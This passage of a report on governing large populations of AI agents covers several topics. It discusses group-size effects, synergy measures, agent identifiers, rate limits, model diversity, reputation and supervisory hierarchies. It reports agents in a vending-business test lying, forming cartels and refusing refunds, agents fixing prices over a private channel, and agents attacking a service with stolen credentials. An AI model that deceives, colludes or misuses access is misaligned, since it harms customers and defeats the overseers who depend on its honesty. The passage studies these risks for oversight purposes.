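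Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. If groups of three succeeded 80% of the time, groups of 15 would succeed about 60% of the time. A steady decline would make 15 the hardest size, but Riedl chose groups of ten for the main experiments because that size seemed to be the hardest. A single trend fitted to all the sizes can therefore obscure the size at which groups do worst.

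Developers also can't be sure that a trend continues beyond the largest group they test. One critical size in the naming game was about 10,000 agents, and running that many live would be expensive.

### Choosing what to measure

A developer who tests groups of agents also has to decide what to measure. In its software-building experiment, Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes that each group accepted. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, this share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but less steeply for newer models. By this measure alone, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview would seem to have learned to coordinate.

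Anthropic also measured code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic calculated the share of code that other agents had written. It then averaged these shares, giving more weight to files that were mostly the agent's own. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low because they mostly kept to their own files.

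Neither number measured quality. Every group produced a bad game, with a baffling interface and a speed that did not suit human players.

Some facts about a population appear only when someone compares its members. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a market that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, in which Claude agents traded goods for 69 employees. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model made better deals. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker. But employees with the weaker model rated their deals almost as fair as employees with the stronger model did. They could not see the deals a stronger model would have got them.

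### Does the group carry information that its members lack?

Information theory provides a more general way to compare a group with its members. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing helps predict another. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and an alarm sounds if the results match. Knowing one result doesn't help predict the alarm, but knowing both is enough to predict it with certainty. Researchers call this information synergistic because it is available only from both agents together. If both agents instead read the same thermometer and the alarm depends on the temperature, either reading is enough, and the information is redundant. Information that only one agent has is unique.

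Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide what two agents, X₁ and X₂, reveal about an outcome Y into these parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic.

X₁ alone reveals the redundant part plus unique₁, and X₂ alone reveals the redundant part plus unique₂. This gives three measurable quantities and four unknowns, so researchers need another rule. A common one sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts the two agents reveal alone. Each coin alone reveals zero bits about the alarm, so the redundant and unique parts are zero, and the one bit the coins reveal together is synergistic.

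The guessing game suits this method because agents that all respond alike do badly. If the total is 10 too low and each of ten agents adds 5, the total ends up 40 too high. Let V_t be the group's error in round t, and X_(k,t) the guess of agent k. One of Riedl's tests calculates

S = I(V_t; V_(t+1)) − Σ_k I(X_(k,t); V_(t+1)).

S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do. Another test checks for synergy between pairs of agents.

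These scores tend to be too high when there are few rounds of data, so Riedl reduced each guess to "high" or "low" and compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke any coordination between them.

The main experiments used three prompts, with 200 groups of ten agents for each. The first prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave every agent a persona, with details such as an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Scores on both tests were above the baseline with all three prompts, but sets of three agents together predicted the group's next error only with the third. Agents given that prompt also differed from one another most consistently.

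The prompts did not significantly change how often groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl takes this to mean that agents need to share a goal and also contribute different things. Three other models gave similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting.

The method is not yet much help to an operator with a single population. In the test based on the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups scored significantly above the baseline at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The evidence for synergy comes from combining hundreds of groups. Riedl also acknowledges that one task is not enough to establish when synergy appears, and that measures based mostly on pairs will miss more complex patterns. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 with ten agents to 499,500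 with a thousand. According to Riedl and Rosas, a full decomposition is infeasible for six or more parts, and the results depend on the parts, outcome and timescale the researcher chooses.

An operator who looks only for synergy could also miss the danger from agents that act alike. Suppose ten agents act in step, so the state of any one of them gives the single bit needed to predict the group's next state. The group's current state gives the same bit, so S = 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl and Rosas count a system's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome. By that standard, a thousand agents that retry together and bring down a server may show no emergence, because watching one of them is enough to predict the crash. An operator who wants to prevent the crash needs to measure redundancy too.

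### Growing an effect from local rules

To explain a group effect as well as detect it, *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing it from explicit local rules, such as what each agent sees and remembers and the order in which agents act. Researchers would choose a harmful effect, guess which rules could produce it, and build a population that follows those rules. If the effect appears, they would test remedies in the same population and then compare the results with a real system. The naming-game researchers did something similar when they reproduced a group's choice from a table of single agents' responses.

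Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the programme with a news feed modelled on Moltbook. Agents saw 48 items, reshuffled each time, and chose which to endorse. The researchers varied whether agents could see earlier endorsements and how many there were. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items. Among those, an item with some endorsements was chosen more often than one with none, but further endorsements made no consistent difference. Items low in the feed got almost no support, however popular they appeared.

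Pierucci and colleagues go too far in describing this as the mechanism behind herding, in which agents converge on the same items because of what others do. Because the order changed each time, a preference for the top of the feed would lead agents to different items. If every agent saw the same order, their convergence would be correlated behaviour, caused by the feed and not by one another. A feed that moved endorsed items up the page would create a feedback loop, since each endorsement would put an item in front of more agents. The experiment identifies one part of that loop, but the paper does not report a test of the whole loop, a remedy, or a comparison with a real feed.

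Reproducing an effect in a simulation also shows only that certain rules are enough to produce it. A real population may produce the same pattern in another way, so it matters to compare the simulation with a real system.

Developers had published very few group tests of any kind by late August 2026. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson found only one in the system cards that developers publish with new models. In that test, Vending Bench Arena, agents run competing vending-machine businesses. It was still useful, because it showed Claude agents lying, forming cartels and refusing to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour partly to training meant to protect the agents from hostile ones. When Anthropic left the training responsible out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. In November, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) described AI research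 as still largely focused on individual agents.

### Recording which agent did what

A file change or a purchase is easier to interpret if one knows which agent made it and for whom. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose giving each running agent a unique identifier. The identifier would belong to the agent rather than its model, because two copies of a model can have different users, tools and histories. If an agent divided a harmful task among helpers, their identifiers could link the helpers back to that agent. Existing substitutes are weaker because several users can share one internet address, and a login token usually works with only one service.

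Chan and colleagues also want a way to link an agent to a legally responsible person or company, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when someone has a legal claim.

Agent identifiers could have helped Hugging Face, which didn't learn whose agents had attacked it until about nine days after the attack began. But those agents were using other people's credentials and had no reason to identify themselves. A service could turn away any agent without an identifier, but it would first have to distinguish agents from people and ordinary software, which is difficult.

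Better incident reports could fill some of the gaps. A company that runs one agent can't see what that agent's messages do to another company's agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents report harmful behaviour they encounter, which would be especially useful when the agent being reported runs on its owner's computer and no company monitors it. Agents can also write convincing false reports, so somebody would have to filter the reports. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025, several public databases accepted reports about AI, but neither governments nor companies had committed to acting on them.

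All this reduces privacy. Anyone who obtained an agent's activity log could learn which websites it often visits and plant harmful instructions there. If people lose their anonymity, some may also be less willing to report wrongdoing or express unusual ideas.

It could also give a few organisations a lot of power. Large platforms might require their own accounts, and the intermediaries that hold people's names would be valuable targets for thieves. Other organisations might certify that agents are safe, but their certificates would be unreliable if they didn't check the agents properly. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead proposes recording the links between agents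 and users on a blockchain, so that no single company controls the register, but a log that many parties can read also creates privacy problems.

Even perfect attribution may not identify anyone at fault. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) reprints an abstract in which the legal scholar Eric Alston points out that many agents can cause harm together even when each is harmless on its own. A court that awards damages needs a defendant who can pay. Alston proposes automatic penalties, arranged before any harm occurs, for cases where the harm comes from interaction and the operators are out of reach. These penalties might compensate victims, but they would not explain how the harm happened.

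### Separating agents and slowing them down

An operator has less to understand if the agents affect one another less. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents achieved this in the software-building experiment by keeping to their own files. We can't tell whether the separation made their games worse, because the Sonnet 5 groups, which shared more code, also produced bad games.

Anthropic's search for security flaws gives a better idea of what is lost by keeping agents separate. The 45 agents that shared a forum found 254 flaws that the separate agents missed, and missed nine that the separate agents found. The group reviewed its members' findings, and another agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and valid. The group also searched more code and used more text, so separation explains at most part of the difference.

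One advantage of separate searches is that their overlap can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed, which would not be possible if the agents shared everything they learned. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The separate agents found 21 flaws in the core code of each project, and the group found 12 of these, or 57%. The group found about 133 of its 266 flaws in that code. If those were 57% of all the flaws there, the total was about 233, and both searches missed about 90. The true numbers are probably higher, because both searches were likely to find the easiest flaws.

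Separation works only if it covers every channel, including ones as unlikely as the package store that OpenAI's agents used.

Chan and colleagues suggest that each online service give agents a separate route in. If a harmful message began to spread, the service could close that route while people carried on as usual. However, agents might avoid the route by using the ordinary website or by writing programs that use it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to whole markets. They expect agents' trade to be closely connected to the human economy unless somebody designs it otherwise. Weaker connections would help contain a crash, but they would also limit what people could gain from the agents' trade.

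Limiting how often each agent can send requests is simpler. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, each program asked for a slot 30 times a second. A limit of one request every ten seconds would have cut the total from 2.4 million to 8,000. If the system's capacity limited the number of accepted jobs, all 117 could still have got through, each delayed by up to about ten seconds. But an operator who registers one agent under ten names gets ten times the limit, so a limit per agent depends on reliable identities, which reduce privacy.

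Markets also use trading halts. Prices began to recover after a halt during the Flash Crash, though one case isn't enough to show that the halt caused the recovery. A similar pause could help agents that keep switching between two servers because their information is a minute old. If no agent can switch for two minutes, the status page has time to show the current load. But if all the agents then see that one server is less busy and move at once, the swings start again, so the operator would have to let them resume at different times.

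Operators can also limit the damage by undoing an agent's actions, as banks do with fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues warn that developers and users may then take less care, and that nobody can undo a physical injury.

### Mixing models

Agents that run on different models are less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose five reviewers each make the wrong decision 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, which is no better than a single reviewer.

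Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each verdict before the reviewers see one another's. Anderson recommends monitoring an agent with a model from a different family. These measures probably help, but only to a limited extent, because even different models often make the same mistakes, as in the trading scenarios that Ross and colleagues tested.

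Variety can also make a population harder to predict. Researchers could calculate which word a group of 10,000 agents would choose because the agents were identical and one table described them all. For a group built on ten models, they would need ten tables and the share of agents using each model, and they might have no tables for agents from unknown makers. An operator may therefore have to choose between a population that is less likely to fail all at once and one whose behaviour is easier to calculate.

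### Reputation, rules and arbitration

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that society should invest as much in the conditions under which agents interact as in making each model behave well. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. If nobody punishes the ten, fewer boats may turn back next time. In the same way, well-behaved agents may lose out to less scrupulous ones.

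A fine can change this only if it is large and likely enough. If a catch is worth 10,000 and one offender in five is fined, the fine has to exceed 50,000 to make fishing unprofitable on average. An operator who can abandon an agent and start another under a new name may never pay the fine.

Reputation has the same weakness. Suppose an agent can gain 100 by cheating once, but would lose a good name worth 10 on each of its next 20 deals. Honesty is then the better choice, because the good name is worth 200 in total. But if the operator can replace the agent for 5, and customers trust newcomers as much as anyone, cheating nets 95 every time. Customers could protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this would hurt the honest ones. Törnberg wants to hold the people or organisations behind agents accountable, because agents themselves are too easy to copy or replace.

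Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing. AI agents can write papers much faster than anyone can check them, so operators would have to earn credits by reviewing before they could submit work. If each paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, the supply of reviews keeps up with the supply of papers. Operators might respond with superficial reviews or agree to approve one another's papers. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, which adds work. Törnberg also proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules to find out whether such rules help.

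Some evidence suggests that enforcing rules matters more than telling agents to follow them. Pierucci and colleagues cite research on simulated markets in which telling agents not to collude could fail when collusion was profitable, while rules enforced by outside software could reduce it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) also uses access controls to separate agents' duties instead of relying on them to follow a policy. It concludes from 474 small writing and curation tasks that a group can be reliable even if its members are not. But restricting what agents see can also be risky. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, agents that received only a subtask often failed to follow ethical constraints that a manager had left out.

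Rules that prevent one problem can cause another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to a summary by Pierucci and colleagues. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on common practices could stop them from flooding a queue. But sellers could use the same forum to fix prices, and Anthropic's agents fixed prices as soon as they had a private channel. Hammond and colleagues also warn, in a passage quoted by Anderson, that groups may develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Penalties for individual agents would do little about these.

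When agents have incompatible instructions, somebody may need to decide between them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) expects that agents with different values will need new forms of arbitration, and trusted bodies to govern the protocols they share. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different language. An arbitrator could have helped them, but would have needed authority from all three users and the power to enforce a decision.

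Baronchelli doubts that one authority will emerge to do this for everyone. It is more likely that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would prefer several institutions with different powers, and judges such arrangements by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to correct it.

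### Putting one agent in charge

An alternative is central orchestration, in which one agent plans the work and assigns it to the others. If 80 agents can all contact one another, there are 3,160 possible connections to watch, compared with 79 if one of them is the coordinator and the rest communicate only through it. An operator can also compare the coordinator's plan with what happened, whereas agents without a coordinator may have no plan.

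There is little evidence for this approach, since having a chief executive made little difference to Anthropic's game-building groups. A coordinator can also spread its mistakes to every agent. If agents can change the same files, as Anthropic's could, they can affect one another without going through the coordinator, so watching its 79 connections would not be enough.

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) doubts that people can keep track of large groups of agents. Davenport puts the limit at perhaps fewer than ten and would outlaw large swarms, but offers no measurements to support that number. A ban would rule out useful work, such as OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on a long-standing mathematics problem.

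Layers of supervisors could raise the limit. If each supervisor follows ten agents, 1,000 agents need 100 supervisors, who report to ten more, who report to one. A warning from an ordinary agent then passes through three summaries before it reaches the operator. If each supervisor passes on 90% of important warnings, the operator hears about only 73% of them.
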